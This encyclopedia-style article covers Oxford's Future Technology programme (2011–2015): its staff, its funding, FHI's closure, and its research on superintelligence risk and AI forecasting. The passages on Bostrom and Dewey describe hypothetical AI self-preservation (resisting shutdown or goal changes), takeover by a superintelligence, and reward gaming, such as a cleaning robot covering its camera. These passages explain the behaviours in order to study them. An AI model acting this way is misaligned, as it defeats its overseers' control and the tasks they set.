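# Researchers of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology

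## The programme, its staff and its manager

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology was a small research group at the University of Oxford that ran from 2011 to 2015 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its members, who called it FutureTech, tried to work out how new technologies might change human life over the next thirty to fifty years. They came from fields including moral philosophy, genomics, economics and nanotechnology. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, they studied some technologies in detail, including machine superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields), and treated others more broadly, such as human enhancement, synthetic biology and surveillance. Two of their works reached a very wide public: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014),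 and a study by Carl Frey and Maike Osborne of which jobs computers could take over.

### Founding, money and end

The money came from the Oxford Martin School, which pays for research that spans departments. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, founded the School in 2005 with the largest gift in Oxford's history, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*. The journalist Tom Ough puts the gift at over £70 million in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part of it went to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom set up the same year to study large questions about the human future, including existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

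The Oxford Martin School approved a second Bostrom project in August 2010. The School's *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010) still called it the "Programme on Future Technologies" and listed its first subjects as the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risks. Bostrom would be director "alongside" Bill Roscoe, a computer scientist who co-directed the School's Institute for the Future of Computing, and the physicist David Deutsch would be senior adviser. The School expected research to begin in the academic year 2010–11, but the earliest dated appointment is that of the project manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in September 2011.

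Roscoe's part in the programme is hard to trace after that. By January 2012 its job advertisements named Bostrom alone as director. Deutsch's involvement is better documented. In May 2012 he joined Bostrom and the engineer Eric Drexler at a seminar on how to analyse the limits of technological progress. The School's list of the programme's publications also includes "Constructor theory", his proposal to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not.

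The fullest account of the programme's funding is in FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), by Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its life. He records that the programme brought in £1.2 million for 2012–2014, plus £225,000 from a private donor he does not name. He counts this as FHI's second round of School funding, after a first round of £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. That fits with the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, which says the School's direct support for FHI ended in 2012. In practice, then, the programme's grant replaced FHI's. According to Sandberg, the School supplied 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, including the programme's share.

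Sources differ by about a year on when the programme ended. The School says that its grant ended in 2015. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his directorship 2011–2014, and Sandberg's figures also end in 2014. But on 22 January 2015 the School still described Daniel Dewey as a fellow of the programme. The programme had advertised a three-year fellowship in early 2012, and anyone who took it up that year would have stayed into 2015, so the main budget may have ended before the last contract did.

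### The tie to FHI, and FHI's closure

The programme and FHI shared a director, offices in Littlegate House and much of their staff. The School lists *Superintelligence*, "Constructor theory" and "The Unilateralist's Curse" under both bodies. The University of Oxford itself confused the two in *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the national assessment of research, which dated both from 2005, six years before the programme began. When a book or paper is said to have come out of the programme, this often means only that its author worked in those offices at the time.

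The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, nine years after the programme ended. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, the department that housed it. The Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the decision followed a review, saying "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that it was a "difficult decision".

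Neither statement explains much. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. Former staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty had meant to stifle their work, but some also faulted FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's scheme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

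In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people, and apologised for it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says that the university denied any link between the email and FHI's closure. The hiring freeze began more than two years before he published the email, so the email cannot have started FHI's decline, though it may have affected FHI's standing afterwards.

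### How the posts came about, and who held them

Ó hÉigeartaigh advertised two research posts in early 2012. Sandberg forwarded both notices to the mailing list of the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to radically improve human biology and extend lifespans. Both notices listed the job under the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI and the Oxford Martin School, with a salary of £29,099 to £39,107 a year.

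The first, which Sandberg forwarded as *Oxford – Postdoc Research Fellowship* (2012), was for the three-year Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". The fellow would study the impacts and risks of machine intelligence, current technical developments and foundational issues, without building any particular AI application. Computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers were welcome to apply.

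A month later the programme advertised a James Martin fellowship on the "Socio-economic Impacts of Technological Change", in a notice that Sandberg forwarded as *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* (2012). This fellowship was for one year full-time or two years part-time. Its subjects included computing, biosecurity and surveillance, and the programme suggested a background in economics, political science, law or sociology. Bostrom's group was therefore offering three times as much full-time work on superintelligence as on economic and social effects, although the jobs study became one of its two best-known products.

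Dewey held the Tamas fellowship. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) gives him that title and says he was based at FHI, and TEDxVienna, which hosted a talk by him, called him a research fellow in the programme. It is less clear who held the James Martin fellowship. Frey's subject fits the advertisement best, but the title isn't enough to identify the holder, because others used it too. Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*, introduced Armstrong as a James Martin research fellow at FHI, and the bookseller Akademibokhandeln gives the philosopher Vincent Müller the same title, without dates.

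Armstrong's tie to the programme is looser than Dewey's. Sandberg reports that FHI hired the two men in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical AI safety, which means making AI systems do what people intend and cause no serious harm. Armstrong's title mentions only FHI. His link to the programme is a paper on famous AI predictions, written with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kaj Sotala, which the School lists among the programme's publications. The evidence for Müller's link is Sandberg's remark that he "joined because of this project".

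Sandberg is a borderline case. The University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* lists his paid post from 2007 as being at FHI and doesn't mention the programme. The university's case study describes him as a fellow of both bodies from 2005, but the programme did not exist then. It seems safest to treat him as a research associate, someone affiliated with the programme but paid from elsewhere. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, belongs on the list only because the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Toby Ord* calls him a research fellow of the programme.

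Drexler was an academic visitor to the programme. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published notes of a conversation with him, and its *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor* (2014) is named after that position. Osborne, who earlier published as Michael Osborne, joined Frey from outside the programme and worked in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science.

In the table below, an asterisk marks a tie to the programme that rests on one source.

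| Person | Kind of tie | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Staff: director | 2011–2014 | Superintelligence, existential risk |
| Bill Roscoe | Director "alongside" Bostrom* | August 2010 | Computing |
| David Deutsch | Senior adviser* | August 2010 | Physics, limits of technology |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Staff: academic project manager | September 2011 – April 2014 | Management, fundraising |
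| Daniel Dewey | Staff: Alexander Tamas Research Fellow | Hired 2012, in post January 2015 | Machine superintelligence |
| Stuart Armstrong | Staff: James Martin fellow at FHI; tie to the programme through a listed paper* | Hired 2011 | AI safety, AI predictions |
| Carl Frey | Staff, exact post uncertain | Uncertain | Technology and employment |
| Vincent Müller | Staff: James Martin Research Fellow at Oxford; tie to the programme through Sandberg's report* | Uncertain | Philosophy of AI |
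| Toby Ord | Staff: research fellow* | Uncertain | Ethics |
| Anders Sandberg | Research associate, with a paid post at FHI* | Uncertain | Existential risk, machine intelligence |
| Eric Drexler | Academic visitor* | October 2014 | Nanotechnology |
| Maike Osborne | Outside collaborator | Jobs study with Frey | Machine learning |
| Kaj Sotala | Outside collaborator* | Paper of 2014 | AI predictions |

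### Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the programme from day to day, had trained as a geneticist. He wrote his doctorate on genome evolution at Trinity College Dublin, which awarded it in June 2012, when he was already working in Oxford. His software for finding overlooked genes found more than a thousand in yeast species, according to the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was the programme's academic project manager from September 2011 to April 2014. From September 2013 to April 2015 he was also senior academic manager of FHI as a whole, in effect a deputy director.

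Ó hÉigeartaigh says that between 2011 and 2015 he took FHI from 5 to 16 full-time staff and more than doubled its annual budget. The starting figure is plausible, since Sandberg remembers only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. The programme paid for only some of FHI's growth. The reinsurance company Amlin gave £900,000 between 2013 and 2016 for a project on systemic risk, which Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped to set up. He writes that it was the first active research partnership between the risk industry and Oxford's philosophers. Sandberg says much the same, but adds "as far as I know".

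Ó hÉigeartaigh moved into fundraising in January 2013 and says he led successful bids for over £6 million from universities, philanthropists and industry. He compiled that total after leaving for Cambridge, so the money may not all have been for Oxford.

He also lists the Winter Intelligence Conference of December 2012 among the events he organised, and describes it as the largest meeting in Europe up to then on artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a human) and its impacts. Sandberg, however, attributes much of FHI's success with its AI meetings to Müller. Ó hÉigeartaigh's research output from the period was comparatively small. Besides the paper on AI predictions, he contributed to a 2014 brief on unprecedented technological risks, which the UK government had requested.

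The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at Cambridge in 2012, and from 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh helped its founders establish it while still employed in Oxford. Sandberg calls him "the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford-Cambridge bus". He became CSER's first executive director in October 2014. The Cambridge Forum's biography describes him as managing the Oxford programme while he held that title, which suggests either that he kept some duties after April 2014 or that the text was out of date.

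CSER and FHI worked on the same core problem, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the programme's manager, kept building links between them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits him with helping to develop a Cambridge–Oxford centre for strategic AI research in 2015, and then the Leverhulme Centre itself, a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. He led CSER's major research projects from 2015 to 2020 and returned as its acting director from 2021 to 2023.

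He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that CSER and the Leverhulme Centre run together on the global risks and governance of advanced AI. RUSI's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile at the London defence think tank, lists him as its director. CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, an undated profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, has the fullest description of his work. It lists his subjects as foresight, the governance of the most advanced AI systems, and the geopolitics of AI. He runs several projects with research leaders in China and co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference. He has also advised the OECD, the United Nations and UK ministers.

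Ó hÉigeartaigh has publicly argued for international agreement on AI. In *The AI Summit was a promising start*, he welcomed the consensus governments reached at the summit as much-needed progress, given the pace of AI development, and urged them to keep up the momentum. He has been interested in international cooperation since at least 2020, when he published on the obstacles to it, including mistrust.

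### Eric Drexler

Drexler was already known for his work on nanotechnology when he came to Oxford, and he worked on it in the programme. His book *Radical Abundance* (2013) is about how nanotechnology could change civilisation. The School lists it under the programme, while FHI counts it among its own books. In October 2014 Nick Beckstead, from the grantmaker, interviewed him about atomically precise manufacturing, which means making objects with control over the position of each atom. He was still lecturing on nanotechnology at the Oxford Martin School in January 2016, after the programme's grant had ended. His later work at FHI was on AI. In the report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. Much of the earlier writing had imagined a single machine with its own goals. According to Ough, Drexler was still working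 on AI governance and strategy in late 2024, some months after FHI closed.

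## Bostrom, Sandberg and Dewey: risks from superintelligent machines

Bostrom wrote the programme's best-known book, which is about a single machine with great abilities and goals of its own, the kind of system that Drexler later moved away from. Sandberg and Dewey worked on the related problems of how well-meaning people come to make reckless decisions and why it is hard to tell a learning machine what its makers want.

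### Nick Bostrom

Bostrom was worried about such machines before the programme began. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, and that its designers, who would choose its initial motivations, should choose friendly ones. In 2009 he began a book on existential risks of every kind, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. According to Sandberg, people at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011 could already read an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom was well into the book when the programme's manager arrived eight months later.

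Bostrom published parts of the argument before the book came out in 2014. "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) contains the two claims about goals that the book depends on. "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), written with Armstrong and Sandberg, is about how to control an AI that only answers questions.

The first claim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. That skill does not determine which goals an agent has. In principle, a machine could outthink every human and still have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis covers only whether such a machine is possible, not how likely engineers are to build one.

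The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems both do better with more computers, energy and money. Even without a survival instinct or a dislike of people, both also have a reason to avoid being switched off or given new goals, since either would result in fewer paperclips or proofs.

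Bostrom then assumes that an AI that can improve its own design might become far more capable than humans, perhaps within a short time, and could then outplan anyone who tried to stop it. If its final goal leaves out something people need, it will treat them as obstacles and their resources as raw material. One of his examples is an AI with the goal of making humans smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things, but once it is strong enough, it can achieve its goal better by putting electrodes in people's facial muscles. The goals that programmers find easiest to write down are mostly simple stand-ins like this for what they care about, so Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be dangerous unless someone first works out how to give it the right goal.

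Critics have attacked Bostrom's assumptions. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against his book, opens with the physicists who checked in 1945 whether an atomic test could ignite the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because they understood the nuclear reactions. Nobody has comparable equations for intelligence, so Bostrom's reasoning can show that a disaster is possible but not how probable it is.

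Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has a more specific objection. He told Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, that the picture of one machine breaking out and taking over the world is out of date, because AI seems to be heading towards many systems. This is a good objection to the assumption about power, since many systems might keep each other in check, but it doesn't address the two claims about goals. If people handed most decisions to a thousand AI systems, each pursuing a slightly wrong goal, humans could lose control without any one machine seizing it. Baum also thinks it "a little harsh" to call the forecast a mistake, as there was no meaningful AI to study when Bostrom was writing, and he allows that the technology may yet move back towards what Bostrom described.

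### The book's influence

The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study submitted with its philosophy research to the 2021 national assessment, reports that the book sold over 250,000 copies in 31 languages and reached more than seven million people. The seven million figure matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube, so it counts views, including repeat views by the same person.

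There is better evidence that the research influenced funding. Open Philanthropy, the US grantmaker, had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI, and its chief executive said *Superintelligence* had helped convince him that the risk was important. The case study also credits Bostrom and his colleagues with influencing Parliament, which is harder to judge. For example, a House of Lords committee recommended more funding for PhD places in AI after Bostrom gave evidence in October 2017, but many other witnesses could have wanted that too.

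Oxford had a reason to emphasise all this, since the assessment helps to decide how much public research money a university receives. The Oxford Martin School, which had paid for some of the work, also had an interest in doing so. In January 2015 it quoted Dewey, then on the programme's staff, as saying that the book, the programme and his own fellowship had all pushed for the kind of research that AI researchers were beginning to accept.

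The book may also have had an effect Bostrom did not want. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Ough suggests that executives like Altman might have been less aware of the power of general AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. When Ough asked about FHI's overall record, Bostrom said it was too early to tell whether it had been good or bad.

### Bostrom's later work

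In FHI's last years, Bostrom also wrote "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), about the possibility that some future discovery will destroy civilisation by default. From 2021 he published with Carl Shulman on how humans should live alongside digital minds. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), published three weeks before FHI closed, he assumed that the arrival of superintelligence had gone well and asked what people would do all day in a "solved world".

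Some readers took *Deep Utopia* as a sign that Bostrom had become more hopeful. He told Ough that his thinking had not fundamentally changed, and that in 2014 the risks had seemed urgent while a detailed picture of the benefits could wait. He also said that the closure of FHI came as a relief. In 2024 he founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit where he is principal researcher. He now prefers shorter projects to books because he thinks they suit this point in history better. "It's all happening now," he said of AI in a newspaper interview quoted by Al-Sibai (2025) in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*.

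*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host country would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. In Bostrom's main example, a single American company sells shares even to rival powers, with each country perhaps limited to a 20% stake. A government with a stake would have less reason to race against the company. Investors could also rely on property law, which Bostrom thinks may be sturdier than a new institution created to govern AGI.

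The obvious objection to the proposal is that it favours the rich. Bostrom answers with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. From data on wealth in general, he estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If the US government nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be slightly higher, at 0.96. He concedes that individuals in poor countries would have very little influence under his proposal, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. He also says that today's arrangements are already close to his model, so the proposal is partly a case against nationalisation.

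His next question was when to build the machine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing it is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. The simplest version of his model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

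(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or, in other words, when x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same sum would allow a risk of no more than a third.

People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer, and Bostrom uses a fuller model to calculate how long the wait should be. As a rough illustration, suppose people have 40 years left on average, so each has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. If a launch today carries a 20% risk and a year of safety work would cut it to 18%, the chance of surviving the launch rises from 80% to 82%. That is a relative improvement of 2.5%, which the deaths during that year cancel out. If the risk instead falls from 50% to 45%, the relative improvement is 10%, and waiting is worthwhile. Unless the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow,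 the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually under ten years. He sums up his recommendation for many of the cases he considers as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

All these calculations count only people alive now. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view, which includes everyone who might ever live. He acknowledges in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, from that point of view, even very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. The two works are consistent, but a government could act very differently depending on which it followed. The lack of an impersonal analysis is a large gap in a paper about optimal timing, and when Bostrom posted the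 paper on an online forum, he added that this analysis "might never get done" and that nobody could settle the best timeline overall without weighing other factors.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for speeding AI up, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His description fits Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly, but it fits less well with the pause at the end or the longer delays that are optimal in the model when the risk is high.

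### Anders Sandberg

Sandberg has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and joined FHI in January 2006. During the programme's years he did much of his work with Bostrom, including "The Unilateralist's Curse", which they wrote with the philosopher Thomas Douglas. The journal *Social Epistemology* published it in 2016, after the programme's grant had ended.

The curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone but disagree about whether it would do good. For example, five laboratories might each work out how to revive an extinct virus and have to decide whether to publish the method. If only one publishes, the method still becomes public. The decision therefore falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

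Suppose that publishing would be harmful, and that each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten laboratories it would be 65%, even though each is as careful as before. The calculation assumes that the laboratories err independently. If they all relied on the same flawed evidence and always erred together, the risk would stay at 10%.

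Under the remedy given in the paper's subtitle, "a Principle of Conformity", people in this position should give weight to what the others think instead of acting on their own judgement alone, for instance by talking it over or going along with the majority. If at least three of the five laboratories had to approve, the chance of a harmful publication would fall from 41% to under 1%.

The same rule also blocks good ideas that most people fail to recognise. If each of five laboratories has only a 30% chance of approving a beneficial publication, the chance of publication is 83% when any one of them can go ahead, but 16% when three must agree. The principle is therefore most attractive where a mistake would be very harmful and impossible to undo, as with a dangerous virus, and much less attractive where a dissenter could try something and stop if it failed.

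Sandberg's other subjects were more speculative. He and Bostrom had written a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a human mind into a computer by reproducing the workings of the brain. He says many ideas from the workshop behind it seemed remote in 2007 but were practical reality by 2023. In "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013), he and Armstrong studied how a civilisation could spread to other galaxies.

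After FHI closed, Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where Ough says he works on a similarly wide range of subjects. In 2025 he was about to publish *Grand Futures*, a very long book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve.

### Daniel Dewey

Dewey, the Tamas fellow, worked on the problem of goals in machines closer to existing ones. His paper "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle" (2014) is about programs that try out actions, receive a numerical reward and learn to do whatever earns more of it. He argued that rewards become harder to design well as these systems grow more general.

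A program that can only move chess pieces has few ways to win except by playing chess. A household robot has more options. If its designer rewards it whenever its camera detects no dirt, the robot might clean the floor, but it might also push the dirt under a carpet or cover the camera. Every new ability adds ways of earning the reward without doing the job, and the designer has to think of them in advance.

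In January 2015 Dewey reached a larger audience with "Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence", which he drafted with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper divides the technical work into checking that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is what people want, protecting the system from attack, and keeping it under human control.

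The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation, released the document after a conference of leading AI researchers. At the same time it published an open letter calling for AI that benefits humanity. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bostrom, and Musk announced $10 million for research grants.

Dewey then moved from doing research to funding it, as the program officer at Open Philanthropy in charge of risks from advanced AI. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), a talk about that job, he gave a better than 10% chance that by 2036 AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He divided the dangers into two kinds. Misalignment risks come from AI systems that do not reliably do what their operators intend. Strategic risks come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of very powerful AI, for example by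 racing each other or by using it against most people's interests. The two are connected because a company that is racing has less time and money to spend on making its systems safe.

The division affected Dewey's grants. He thought that universities already had people with the right skills to work on misalignment, and Open Philanthropy made large grants to Russell's centre at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. The two priorities were reward learning and reliability. In reward learning, an AI works out what people want by interacting with them and acts cautiously when it is unsure. This is a possible answer to the problem in Dewey's 2014 paper, because the designer no longer has to write down the whole reward in advance. Reliability means that a system behaves as well in new situations as it did in training.

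Dewey was much less confident about strategic risks. No academic field combined knowledge of AI with knowledge of geopolitics and the history of technology, and he said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build one. It was funding only a few groups for this work, including FHI, his former employer.

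## Armstrong, Sotala and Müller: testing predictions about AI

Dewey's estimate for 2036 was one of many forecasts about AI with specific dates, and a funder who acts on such a forecast needs to know how far to trust it. Three people connected with the programme had already looked into this. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined what earlier predictions had in common, and Vincent Müller worked with Bostrom to ask AI researchers for new ones.

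### The database of predictions

Armstrong had a background in mathematics and computational biochemistry. Sotala was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), a US nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Two other MIRI researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied the 95 about when a machine would match human cognitive abilities.

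People had phrased their predictions in many ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" became 2032. If someone named the year by which AI was 50% likely, he used that year. When people had predicted only superintelligence, or AI slightly below human level, he used their date without adjusting it.

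Vague wording was harder to code. If someone wrote in 2000 that AI would arrive "within about 100 years", Armstrong's rule for ranges would give 2050, halfway between 2000 and 2100. "In about 100 years" would give 2100. The research group AI Impacts used these two phrases to illustrate the problem in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, since people who say them probably don't disagree by 50 years. Armstrong read extracts from the original texts before deciding such cases, and he and Sotala published the spreadsheet so that others could try their own readings.

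They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient for a predictor because it is close enough to make the work seem relevant but far enough off that nobody can refute it during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. The predicted date fell within five years of the predictor's expected death in only 12 of the 55 cases where they could estimate life expectancy.

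The predictions in this sample do cluster, but they don't establish that AI has "always" been twenty years away. Showing that would require predictions spread evenly over the decades, and AI Impacts noted that most of these date from a single twenty-year period. The six from before 1980 in its version of the data were unusually optimistic.

### The spreadsheet error

The comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached the prediction, but not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had treated everyone whose method was entered as "expert authority", one of eight possible entries, as an expert and everyone else as a non-expert. An AI researcher who gave a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on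 experts' opinions counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

Both men accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) blamed a misunderstanding between the two about what the data meant, and added that Grace could find the mistake only because they had shared the data. By then they had repeated the finding in their 2014 paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

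AI Impacts had also removed duplicates, survey results that the database had counted as single predictions, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. It added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. The median date under Armstrong's coding stayed at 2030, but the dates differed considerably between groups when AI Impacts sorted people by what they worked on. The table shows AI Impacts' medians for predictions made since 2000, which use a slightly different coding, next to percentages that Armstrong calculated for Grace's article.

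| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share of all predictions falling 10–25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Still, predicted dates do seem to vary with the forecaster's field. People who expect AI soon may be more likely to choose to work on general intelligence, so the pattern doesn't show that researchers in that field are better informed. People who publish predictions may also be unusual. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

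After all this, the best-supported finding is that the predictions disagreed widely. Even without the predictions for after 2100, the dates in the original database had a standard deviation of 26 years, so at most a few of the people who made them could have been nearly right.

### When to trust an expert

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh extended the work from predicted dates to any claim about future AI that evidence could prove wrong. According to MIRI's *New Paper* (2014), Sotala contributed while he was a researcher at MIRI.

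The paper sorts predictions by what they claim. Some give a date or an outcome, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. Others describe a scenario, for example that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is cheap to run and easy to copy. Some are plans, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it. The rest are about obstacles to AI or how AI systems in general will behave.

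The paper also sorts predictions by method: causal models, trends extended without knowing their cause, "the outside view" (reasoning from cases that seem similar), philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most predictions mix several of these. Separating them helps because a reader can examine a model's assumptions but has to take a bare judgement on trust.

Trends are difficult to examine in this way, so Armstrong and his co-authors suggested imagining that history had been slightly different. The economist Robin Hanson had used the timing of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict when the next one would come. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and his method would have given a different date for AI. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, passes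 this test more easily. It is hard to imagine that computing would have stopped improving in any recent history with a working market economy and no great catastrophe.

They relied on the psychologist James Shanteau's work on expert judgement. He found that experts' performance depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when a problem is repetitive, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the arrival of human-level AI has almost none of these advantages, because the event happens once and the feedback may take decades. Experts can improve their predictions by dividing up the problem, or by building a simple model and using its answer instead of their own hunch.

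AI is also hard to predict because it may need new ideas as well as hard work. Project managers can often estimate how long hard work will take, but nobody has a good way of timing an insight. The authors' example was predicting when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of that rank. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems. The researchers' date now looks much too late, whereas the early AI pioneers' predictions were decades too early.

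The paper's first case study covers those pioneers. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed that ten people spend a summer at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. They had relevant experience (some had built computers) and had divided the problem sensibly. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, ridiculed the field. A careful reader at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth researchers over Dreyfus, but he correctly predicted that ambiguous language would cause the field great trouble.

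Dreyfus's record looked better in 2014 than it does now. He had suggested that digital computers might be near their limits, but they have since become very good at handling ambiguous language. The Dartmouth group badly underestimated the time needed, though it was much less wrong about what was possible.

The paper's most thorough test was of Kurzweil, who had made a long series of predictions for 2009 in a book published ten years earlier. The authors divided them into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. A statement counted as true if it was true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments between them, and each judged at least ten statements:

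- 146 "true" and 82 "weakly true"
- 73 "weakly false" and 172 "false"
- 58 that they could not classify

Of 531 assessments, 228, or 43%, were favourable. The paper gives 42% because it adds two rounded percentages. One volunteer assessed every statement and so supplied about a third of the assessments, but averaging the volunteers' separate results made little difference.

The authors found this score impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They admitted that this impression was subjective, and they had no other forecaster's score to compare it with. Kurzweil's own reviews were far more generous, and in one he counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct. By counting most of his misses as successes, he was learning little from them. The authors concluded that his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

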